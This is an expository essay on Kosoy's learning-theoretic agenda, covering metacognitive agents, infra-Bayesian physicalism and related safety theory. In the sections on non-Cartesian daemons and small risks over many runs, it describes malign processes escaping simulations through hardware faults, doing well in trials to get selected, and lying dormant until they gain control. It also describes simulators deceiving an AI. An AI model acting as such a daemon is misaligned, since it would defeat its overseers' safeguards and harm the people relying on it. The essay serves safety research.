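### Trial and error inside a computer

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this a metacognitive agent and gives it two interfaces. The external interface lets it take actions and receive observations, like every agent so far, and the internal interface lets it run any program and see the output. Kosoy originally called the idea Turing reinforcement learning, but dropped the name because "reinforcement learning" suggests an environment without traps.

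The agent learns about programs much as it learns about the world. It may believe that a river will flood if a certain simulation ends with the water above a given level, before it knows how the simulation ends. It can then learn something about the river by running the simulation. The agent's whole prior over possible worlds can also be a program, which it can run and study like any other.

This helps with traps because a mistake in a simulation is not final. In the earlier panel of switches, the agent sets each switch once, and finding the best settings is NP-hard. A metacognitive agent can first run a program that calculates how many of the possible rules each list of settings would satisfy. With 20 switches there are about a million lists, so at 1,000 lists per second the agent can check them all in under 18 minutes before it touches the real panel.

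With 100 switches there are too many lists to check, so the agent has to find a pattern. It might discover that every rule involves only neighbouring switches, and could then work out the best settings quickly from left to right. Kosoy has sketched a model with two algorithms for this purpose. One studies the agent's prior by running it as a simulator and looks for a simpler description of it. The other uses that description, which might identify a set of actions that cause no long-term loss, to plan real actions. The algorithm that studies the prior need not be cautious, since a simulated disaster does no real harm.

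The agent can also do this work before it needs the answer. Suppose a short program predicts landslides accurately but takes an hour, and the agent will have one second to decide. A much longer program gives the same predictions immediately. Learning the longer program from real landslides would take a huge number of observations. An agent with spare computing time can instead discover in advance that the two programs always agree, then use the longer, faster one to decide.

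The internal interface helps an agent use its existing knowledge better when acting on it badly would be fatal, but it does not make NP-hard problems easy in general. Kosoy calls the guarantee opportunistic because the agent gains only when its current beliefs happen to have a simpler description that it can find. The interface also does not help in the two-button world, where no program can reveal which button is good.

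### How many programs the agent has to run

Kosoy suggests starting from research on finite automata, machines that read their input one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton if they can run it on inputs of their choice and receive a counterexample whenever they guess wrong. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of states.

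The agent has to find counterexamples itself, which it can do by testing its guess on random inputs. If the guess is wrong on 1% of inputs, 300 tests have about a 95% chance of exposing the error. Each test is another run, so an agent that learns many such patterns would run programs thousands or millions of times.

The agent also has to choose which programs to run. Kosoy contrasts this with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which learns from theorems that arrive in a fixed order. She expects a fixed order to be astronomically inefficient. Choosing the programs should make learning much faster, but a daemon could then influence which ones the agent chooses.

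### Where the assumption fails

The proposal depends on Kosoy's approximation that running most programs does no irreversible harm. If so, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations. The approximation is reasonable for ordinary software, since a chess program can lose a million simulated games without damaging anything. But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds in a footnote that some programs are probably exceptions, because their code might exploit a hardware fault.

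Kosoy's example of a non-Cartesian daemon is a metacognitive agent that is certain that running programs never has side effects. Such an agent might simulate a malign agent, which then escapes from the simulation and affects the outside world. The metacognitive agent would then have entered a trap by running a simulation, without choosing a harmful action through its external interface.

This can happen even if the agent has exactly the goals its user wants. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes calling an AI aligned if it maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. A user who knows that computers have faults assigns some probability to harmful side effects, so an agent that assigns them zero probability fails this test because of its beliefs.

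The agent's certainty can be written as a condition on its hypotheses. Let $h$ be the history, $a$ the agent's next action, $p$ the program it runs, and $e$ the observation and reward that follow. Every hypothesis $\nu$ in its class satisfies

$$\nu(e \mid h,a,p) = \nu(e \mid h,a,p') \quad\text{for all programs } p \text{ and } p'.$$

Running a program may change which action the agent chooses, but for a given action, running it doesn't affect what happens next. The agent places the computer it has gained on its own side of the Cartesian boundary.

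An agent that assigns zero probability to its computation affecting the world can't learn otherwise from any evidence, including harmless side effects. Suppose a thermometer in the room rises whenever the machine runs a long program, and the readings are 1,000 times more likely if computation heats the room than if it doesn't. An agent that began with a 0.1% credence that computation heats the room now has a credence of about 50%, while one that began with zero still has zero and has to attribute the readings to the weather or to chance.

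If the agent allows that computations may have side effects, running a program becomes an action that may enter a trap. Suppose the agent must run one of two programs to keep earning reward. One returns a useful answer and the other causes permanent ruin, and the agent has no safe way to tell which is which. This is the two-button world with programs in place of buttons, so no policy has low regret both when the first program is the ruinous one and when the second is.

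An agent can calculate whether an ordinary action is safe before taking it, but calculating whether a program is safe to run means running other programs, which may carry risks of their own. This regress ends only if the agent starts with some computations it can rely on, as the Expanding Safety Envelope starts with known safe actions. Inspecting code before running it may be enough in simple cases, but no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do.

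### Systems with almost no outputs

Restricting what a system can say or do offers little protection against non-Cartesian daemons. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* classifies AI systems by the kinds of attack they are open to. One example is a system that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and sees the same kinds of pictures in use as in training. A Cartesian daemon has little opportunity to attack, because the system has only two possible outputs and there is no change of circumstances to wait for. Kosoy still lists non-Cartesian daemons as a danger to such a system.

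Kosoy considers a system much safer if it only ever receives artificial data unrelated to the real world, as a program that learns Go by playing itself does. A process inside such a system would have no obvious way to learn about the world it would attack. She later qualified this, noting that a malign hypothesis might infer the system's source code from its past actions, and then infer something about the universe from the code. In a metacognitive agent, it could infer the code by matching the actions to the output of a particular program. She thinks it is unclear whether real source code contains enough information for this to work.

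A metacognitive agent is more exposed than the Go program. Its beliefs about computations and its beliefs about the outside world depend on each other, so the programs it runs may contain detailed models of the computer's surroundings.

### Small risks over many runs

Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, independently of the others. This figure and those below are invented to illustrate how the risk grows.

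| Runs | Chance of escaping harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

An agent that runs many programs can therefore come to harm even if most programs are harmless. To keep the total risk of harm below 1% over a million runs, the risk per run must be at most about one in 100 million.

The calculation assumes independence, which can fail in either direction. Suppose the hardware has a 1% chance of having a certain fault, and each run on faulty hardware has a 1% chance of triggering it. The chance of harm on the first run is again 1 in 10,000. But over 10,000 runs the total chance of harm is only about 1%, because runs on sound hardware do no harm.

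Kosoy makes a similar point about a different danger, attacks by a malign AI inside a simulation. She imagines an AI that predicts what a person would write after many simulated periods of work, each with a 0.1% chance of a successful attack. Over 1,000 independent periods, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 63%. (Her post gives 37%, which is the chance that no attack succeeds.) If the predictor already has enough information to determine whether such an attack would succeed, every period has the same result, and the total risk falls to 0.1%.

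A daemon that influences when the agent runs it can make the total risk far higher than a calculation that assumes independence suggests. Suppose a pool of 10,000 programs contains one daemon, which can do harm only when it has a lot of memory. If the agent picks 100 programs at random to run with a lot of memory, the risk is 1%. If it first tries every program with little memory and then picks the 100 with the best results, the daemon has a reason to do well in the trial. If it succeeds, harm is certain, even though the pool still contains only one daemon.

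A daemon can also stay harmless until the agent controls something important. After 10,000 harmless runs, a statistician who assumed the runs were independent would conclude with 95% confidence that the risk per run is below about 3 in 10,000, but that conclusion is worthless if the daemon is waiting. Even if it isn't, the record would contain no fatal side effects, because an agent can only record runs it survives. AIXI grows bolder the longer it survives for the same reason.

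### Running a random version of the code

Kosoy suggests in a footnote that the agent could partly randomise the exact code it runs each time. Many different programs compute the same function, and if a side effect depends on the details of how the machine executes the code, most of these programs may not produce it.

Suppose one version in 1,000 is harmful. Someone who always runs the same version has no protection if that version is the harmful one, whether by chance or because a daemon arranged it. Choosing at random reduces the risk to 0.1% per draw, but the risk accumulates, reaching about 9.5% over 100 draws. To keep that total below 1%, no more than about one version in 10,000 can be harmful.

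Whether the agent should draw a new version for every run depends on whether the daemon can adapt. If the fault is fixed, so that the harm depends only on the version and a version that runs safely once will always do so, the agent should draw once and reuse the result. Its total risk over 100 runs would then be 0.1% instead of 9.5%. But reuse gives a daemon that learns time to find out which version is running and adapt to it, so new draws are better against that kind of daemon.

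Randomisation also depends on several assumptions:

- Harmful versions are rare.
- The harm comes from the details of the code. If any version that runs for long enough overheats the machine, rewriting the code doesn't help.
- The program that produces the random versions is itself safe, and no daemon can influence its choices.

The last assumption brings back the regress, but the regress is milder because engineers could check one small program far more thoroughly than all the programs the agent might want to run.

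Kosoy also mentions homomorphic cryptography as a way to reduce the danger from non-Cartesian daemons. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. It would presumably hide from a daemon what the hardware is physically doing to run it, so the daemon could not aim for a particular side effect. It is much slower than ordinary computation, and a Cartesian daemon can still do harm through the answer once someone decrypts it.

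### The link to quantilisation

The same footnote says that randomising code might be related to quantilisation, an idea of Taylor's. A quantiliser does not take the best option it can find. It starts from a baseline distribution over options, keeps the best-scoring fraction $\varphi$, and picks from that fraction at random. No option then becomes more than $1/\varphi$ times as likely as under the baseline. If the baseline leads to harm with probability $\varepsilon$, the quantiliser's risk is at most

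$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varphi}.$$

Kosoy relies on this bound in her proposal for choosing among actions a person might take. For code, the baseline could be a random choice among versions of a program. Suppose again that one version in 1,000 is harmful, but the agent now wants a fast version.

| Versions the agent chooses from | Highest possible risk per choice | Risk over 100 independent choices at that rate |
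|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| The fastest 10% | 1% | 63% |
| The fastest 1% | 10% | 99.997% |
| The fastest 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing at random from all versions is the special case with no optimisation. The more strongly the agent favours speed, the weaker the guarantee, because the harmful versions might all be among the fastest. In the last row, the bound does not rule out the agent picking a harmful version every time, as an ordinary optimiser might.

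The bound holds even if every harmful option scores well, so it needs no assumption about how clever a daemon is. It does require a baseline with a known and very small share of harmful options. Programs that people already run have a long safe record and could supply this baseline, but a metacognitive agent would probably need many programs unlike any of them.

### A prior that allows for side effects

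*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions another remedy, "prior shaping", which means designing the agent's prior to deal with possible side effects of computations. The agent would then weigh the value of a program's answer against the danger of running it.

Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step, and a certain program would let it plan better and earn 0.81. If running the program causes permanent ruin with probability $q$, it is worth running when

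$$(1-q)\times 0.81 > 0.8,$$

which means that $q$ must be below about 1.2%. If the program would raise the reward only to 0.8001, $q$ must be below about 1 in 8,000. The agent would accept a small risk for an important answer and leave idle questions alone.

The result depends on the probabilities in the prior. If the agent gives every unfamiliar program a 5% chance of causing ruin, it runs neither of these programs. This is Kosoy's "Bayesian paranoia" again, now applied to running computations. If the prior gives side effects too little probability, or assigns it to the wrong programs, the agent behaves almost as if it were certain that programs have no side effects.

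A good prior would therefore have to encode which kinds of program are dangerous, and Kosoy does not specify such a prior. People know that hardware has faults, but they don't know which programs would trigger the undiscovered ones. The agent also needs a safe way to do the weighing, because the weighing is itself a computation.

Kosoy suggests all these remedies but proves no theorems about them. In a later review of her agenda, she wrote that metacognitive agents seemed increasingly important but had yet to be analyzed in depth. In her sketch of how such agents could deal with traps, she still treats running programs as harmless. She does not know how much performance an agent would lose by allowing for side effects. She writes that the loss may be small, or that it may be possible to prove that a significant loss is unavoidable.

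## Theories that remove the boundary between agent and world

Even with cautious priors or randomised code, an agent's hypotheses still describe what will follow its own actions. Some researchers instead want hypotheses that describe the whole universe, including the machine that runs the agent. In such hypotheses, running a program is a physical event like any other. Whether such a theory helps an agent avoid traps or protects it against non-Cartesian daemons is a separate question.

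### How inputs and outputs privilege one agent

AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs that reproduce its own observations. Physicists also favour simplicity, but in equations for particles or fields. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that equations for the colours on one person's retina would be extremely complicated. To predict camera pixels from physics, an agent needs what *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) calls bridge rules. These specify where the agent is in the universe, how the state of the world becomes pixels, and how the agent's signals move its motors. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

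This can matter even though Solomonoff induction makes only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes before it predicts as well as any thousand-bit program. Kosoy and Appel argue that practical algorithms can be much slower. In the password game, learning time grows exponentially with the length of the password. Even if mistakes are rare, a single one may be important.

A second problem appears when someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. "All pixels are black" is a very simple event in terms of the agent's inputs, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change at that moment is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. If the exception takes 15 extra bits, the hypothesis has about 1/33,000 of the weight of ordinary physics. In a description of the universe, however, a camera is a complicated object with no special importance, and Kosoy and Appel estimate that the exception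 would add about the length of the agent's source code. Even if that code were only 1,000 bits long, the relative weight would be about $10^{-301}$.

The same reasoning should make "Bayesian paranoia" less likely, since a world that punishes the agent for lifting its left arm also has to single out that agent. But Kosoy and Appel do not prove that this rules out dogmatic priors, and a prior over universes still depends on the language used to describe them.

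A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it gets no evidence for evolution from the fact that evolution explains its existence. Finally, it is especially vulnerable to the malign-prior attack, because simulators can put a copy of its data where a much shorter bridge rule can locate it.

### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

Kosoy and Appel's alternative builds on their earlier theory, infra-Bayesianism. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says they developed it for cases where the true environment may lie outside the agent's hypothesis class. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), no agent can treat every environment as possible.

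An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose an agent predicts one binary digit per step and earns 1 point for each correct prediction. Every second digit is 0, and a machine too complex for the agent to model produces the rest. The agent can use the hypothesis that contains every distribution in which every second digit is 0. The agent then predicts 0 for those digits and flips a coin for the others, which earns 0.75 points per step on average whatever the machine does.

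The agent judges a policy by the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages over its prior. If hypothesis $H_i$ has weight $w_i$, the agent chooses the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_i w_i \min_{\mu\in H_i}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[\text{total reward}\right].$$

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, by contrast, takes the worst case over all the hypotheses it finds credible.

A reader objected that people do not choose policies by the worst case, which might be a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replied that a hypothesis can cap the probability of a stroke, and an agent can learn that this hypothesis is true. The agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. Another critic doubted that the first AI systems able to threaten the world would be coherent enough for such an ideal to describe them. Kosoy guesses that the theory will still give useful insights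 into real systems if they are treated as approximations of the ideal.

Infra-Bayesianism does not solve traps. If the two environments of the two-button world are separate hypotheses, the class is still unlearnable. If a single hypothesis contains both, pressing at random guarantees half the maximum and no policy guarantees more, so random pressing has zero regret measured against that guarantee. Half of all runs still end in ruin, as with the fair coin inside the environment.

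### Which programs does the universe run?

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy has since renamed Formal Computational Realism, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computations. The physical part is a set of possible states of the universe, and this set can differ between hypotheses. The computational part is a set $\Gamma$ of "computational universes", each of which lists an output for every program under consideration. Only one of these lists is correct, and the agent does not know which.

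A calculation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe runs. It assigns each physical state a set $\alpha$ of computational universes that the state does not distinguish between. A program is running if every member of $\alpha$ gives it the same output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If $\alpha$ contains one universe where the answer is 42 and another where it is 16, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody has worked it out, typed it into a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

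A toy case with one program and one lamp shows how the transform works. The program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. Its hypothesis links the output to the lamp as follows:

| | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| If the program's output is 0 | 90% | 10% |
| If the program's output is 1 | 30% | 70% |

Whatever the program outputs, the lamp is off at least 30% of the time and on at least 10% of the time. That 40% could occur even if nothing ran the program. The other 60% is all "off" in the first row and all "on" in the second. In those cases the lamp's state depends on the output, so something must have computed it. The program therefore runs with a probability of at least 60%.

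The transform reaches this result by testing each candidate $\alpha$, replacing the program's output with any other output that $\alpha$ permits while leaving the lamp as it is. The hypothesis must still allow the outcome. If the program never ran, changing its output from 0 to 1 would still leave a lamp that is off 90% of the time, which the second row excludes. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for any two rows, the probability that the program is not running is at most one minus the total variation distance between the rows. This distance is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that never give the same outcome.

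The test needs a set of distributions. If the agent had a single distribution over the output, such as 50% for each value, replacing 0 with 1 would always produce something the hypothesis excludes. Every program would then count as running under the transform. This is why Kosoy thinks a physicalist theory requires infra-Bayesianism rather than ordinary probability.

### Finding the agent and choosing a policy

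A physicalist agent locates itself in the universe by working out which inputs the universe runs its source code on, so it needs no bridge rule to locate its camera. A hypothesis may predict no copies of the agent, one copy or several. If it predicts none, it has little influence on what the agent does, because the agent's choices make no difference under that hypothesis.

Kosoy and Appel also define the agent's goals in terms of computations. Its loss function, which measures how bad an outcome is, depends on which programs are running and what they output. The agent can therefore value things it will never observe. For example, an agent that wants more diamonds can care whether the universe runs a computation in which diamonds exist.

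To evaluate a policy, the agent considers only cases where the outputs of its own code match that policy, and takes the highest expected loss that the hypothesis allows. It counts an action only if its computer is working correctly and its code also ran at every earlier step in the history. Without the second condition, it would be responsible for copies that someone had started with false memories.

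If an agent really is separate from its environment, this procedure gives each policy the same value as the ordinary theory does. Kosoy and Appel prove this provided that the agent's computer does not run extra copies of the agent. The two-button world satisfies this condition, so it remains unlearnable.

The framework leaves out much of real physics because its states are ordinary possibilities with probabilities, while the universe follows quantum mechanics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) extends it toward quantum mechanics but calls it "still somewhat tentative".

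### The monotonicity problem

In the lamp example, 60% is only a lower limit, because the original bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it is not running. A closer look at the universe could always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it must allow for every program that might be running unnoticed.

Suppose an agent's loss is 1 if a certain program runs anywhere and 0.2 if it doesn't. The agent can't rule out that the program is already running somewhere, so its worst case is 1 whether it starts the program or not, and it has no reason to leave the program off. In effect, the theory allows only goals for which running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

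For a selfish agent, the principle makes death the worst possible outcome, however unpleasant life is. In the version they define for such agents, only the best-off copy counts, so creating another copy never does harm. Most people disagree, since they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists.
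- The formalism contains a mistake.
- No agent has died before, so none can be certain what follows. Someone who prefers death to a bad life may simply give some weight to an afterlife.
- The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

In a review added to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

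### Assuming that a program needs a reason to run

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, whose mathematics is Kosoy's, removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The original transform, now called "liberal", allows every pattern of running programs that fits the hypothesis. The new "conservative" version starts from the patterns with the fewest running programs. In the example above, if nothing in the hypothesis depends on the program, the agent can now conclude that the program is not running. Leaving it off has a loss of 0.2 and starting it has a loss of 1, so the agent leaves it off.

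A drawback of the conservative transform is that learning more can add a possibility, when it should let the agent rule possibilities out. Suppose the agent knows nothing about how computations and physics are related. The conservative transform then implies with certainty that they are unconnected and that the program is not running. If the agent learns that the program's output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, because in this theory nothing can know a result that nobody has computed. The liberal transform allows for that possibility from the start.

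*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the absence of a learning theory as the largest remaining gap. It defines which hypotheses a physicalist agent can hold, but it gives neither a definition of physicalist regret that an agent could make small nor a regret bound. Kosoy also thinks one consequence of monotonicity still applies to a learning agent, which may be able to learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. If so, the agent could never be sure from experience that no daemon was running.

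### Why two physicalist agents should agree

Kosoy and Appel do not claim that physicalism makes a simulation-based attack impossible. Their claim is that it removes the large advantage that a simpler bridge rule gives to the false hypothesis. The following lengths, in bits, are invented:

| | True universe | Simulators' universe |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 100 | 95 |
| Bridge rule | 250 | 150 |
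| Total for a Cartesian agent | 350 | 245 |
| Total for a physicalist agent | 100 | 95 |

The Cartesian agent favours the simulation by about $4\times10^{31}$ to 1. The physicalist agent favours it by only 32 to 1, so the true hypothesis keeps about 3% of the combined weight. A method that acts only when all credible hypotheses agree, such as the consensus algorithm, can still take the true hypothesis into account. But if the laws of the simulators' universe were 20 bits shorter than ours, the simulation hypothesis would have an advantage of a million to one even without bridge rules.

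*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* goes further with the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which holds that if two physicalist agents in the same universe start with similar priors and share most of their evidence, they will reach similar beliefs. Kosoy states the conjecture informally and has not proved it. It still needs a precise definition of "beliefs", because the theory has no general rule for updating them and agreement has to refer to how the agents behave.

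Her argument compares Alice, who is very influential, with Bob, who is not. If both are Cartesian agents, Alice has more reason to suspect that she is in a simulation, because simulators gain more by deceiving her. Bob doubts that anyone would simulate his point of view. They can share all their evidence and still disagree, because each agent's prior describes only that agent's observations.

Now suppose that both are physicalists and Alice observes Bob closely. Anyone who simulates Alice's surroundings must also simulate Bob. Bob is wherever his program runs, so he expects to find himself in that simulation too, even though its purpose is to deceive Alice. Both should therefore give the simulation hypothesis similar credence. If Alice is an AI and Bob is her user, she won't act on such a hypothesis when he would find it absurd.

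The simulators might save effort by simulating Bob only well enough to fool Alice. If the real Bob would not recognise this crude copy as himself, he would not expect to be in the simulation, and the agreement would fail. Kosoy replies that it is unclear whether a crude copy could work, because Alice must be unable to tell it from a real person. As a precaution, designers could make the procedure that identifies Bob accept low-fidelity copies.

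The first part of the reply is strongest if Alice knows Bob well. An AI that receives only a few typed messages from its user could mistake something much simpler for that user. The second part is risky because a procedure that accepts crude copies of Bob may also accept things that are not Bob in any sense he cares about.

The argument also requires the user to be a physicalist agent, which Kosoy considers uncertain. She has sketched an alternative, a "transcartesian" agent, which gives a privileged position to the user instead of itself. It could still come to believe in an unlikely simulation, but only one that the user would find equally convincing.

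### Different priors, traps and side effects

Even if the conjecture is true, an AI and its user may start with somewhat different priors. Kosoy writes that the difference doesn't matter in a learnable setting, because experience corrects it. She admits that it matters in the real world, which contains traps, though "perhaps not critically".

The earlier example of the safe action and the irreversible button shows why a difference between the user's prior and the AI's could be critical. The safe action earns 0.8 per step. Suppose the user gives a probability of 0.7 to the button being good, and the AI gives 0.9. By its own beliefs the AI should press, because it expects 0.9 per step from the button. By the user's beliefs, pressing loses 0.1 per step on average, and the AI can't reverse it even if later evidence shows the button was bad. Kosoy suggests that the AI might have to infer the user's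 prior and rely on it more heavily.

Physicalism makes more of a difference for non-Cartesian daemons. A physicalist hypothesis covers both a program and the memory near it, so it can include damage the program does while running. A physicalist agent can also object to a computation itself. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an agent that wanted to know how a person would react to something terrible could make a rough estimate instead of simulating that person's suffering in detail.

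An agent that can represent a danger may still fail to avoid it. The same post notes that formal guarantees still require assumptions, such as an uncorrupted memory, that a daemon might violate. Fear of harmful computations could also prevent the agent from learning, and the post suggests that the agent might have to ignore this kind of harm on one trusted computer.

Kosoy's own sketch of how a physicalist agent could learn makes a similar exception. The agent has three parts: a simulator that runs programs, a learner that studies the results, and a controller that acts in the world. The sketch leaves out the side effects of programs in the simulator, because accounting for them would usually rule out the unlimited experiments that learning requires.

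She recognises that this might allow non-Cartesian daemons, and gives three reasons to think the danger is limited. First, the agent receives no observations from outside during training, so a process inside it is unlikely to learn how to attack the hardware. Second, after training, the agent considers the effects of the program it gives to the controller. Third, it might be able to modify itself to become safer. The first reason is the most persuasive, but it doesn't cover a program that triggers a hardware fault by accident. Self-modification would come too late if the damage happens during training.

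In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists three possible sources of overhead in an AI design based on this theory: the unusual structure of its loss function, a prior adjusted for traps, and a prior adjusted for side effects of computation. A Cartesian agent would also need the last two adjustments.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein instead kept the agent's actions and observations but enlarged its hypothesis class to include agents like itself. Their agents and environments can all consult a reflective oracle, which takes a program and a threshold and outputs whether the probability that the program prints 1 is above or below that threshold. The program may itself use the oracle.

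A program could query the oracle about whether the program will print 1 with a probability above one half, then do the opposite of the answer. This causes no contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold exactly. If it answers "above" half of the time, the program prints 1 half of the time, so the random answer is allowed.

Wyeth and Hutter's reflective AIXI uses such an oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also has agents predict their own actions together with their observations. Such agents can recognise that they are part of the world and that others may be reasoning about them. But the two-button world contains no other agents, and an oracle for programs does not reveal which button is good, so the trap remains. The theory is also poorly suited to non-Cartesian daemons, because no machine has to compute the oracle's answers.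 The model therefore leaves out the physical side effects of computation that cause the harm.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames do not remove the boundary, but they let a theorist draw it in different places. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a table that gives the resulting world for each pair. For an agent deciding whether to run an unfamiliar program, the frame might be:

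| | The hardware is sound | The hardware has a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program | Useful answer | Permanent damage |
| Do not run it | No answer, no damage | No answer, no damage |

The agent can ensure a result if some row contains only worlds with that result. Here it can ensure no damage, by not running the program, but it can't ensure a useful answer. A theorist could also draw the boundary around only the part of the machine that chooses programs, and treat the memory and processor as part of the environment.

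Frames can therefore represent both a trap and a harmful side effect, and they make explicit which parts of a machine count as the agent. They contain no prior, rewards or learning rule, so they don't help the agent find out which column it is in. Kosoy mentions in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that frames might be formally related to a physicalist method for detecting which computations are agents, but does not try to spell out the connection.
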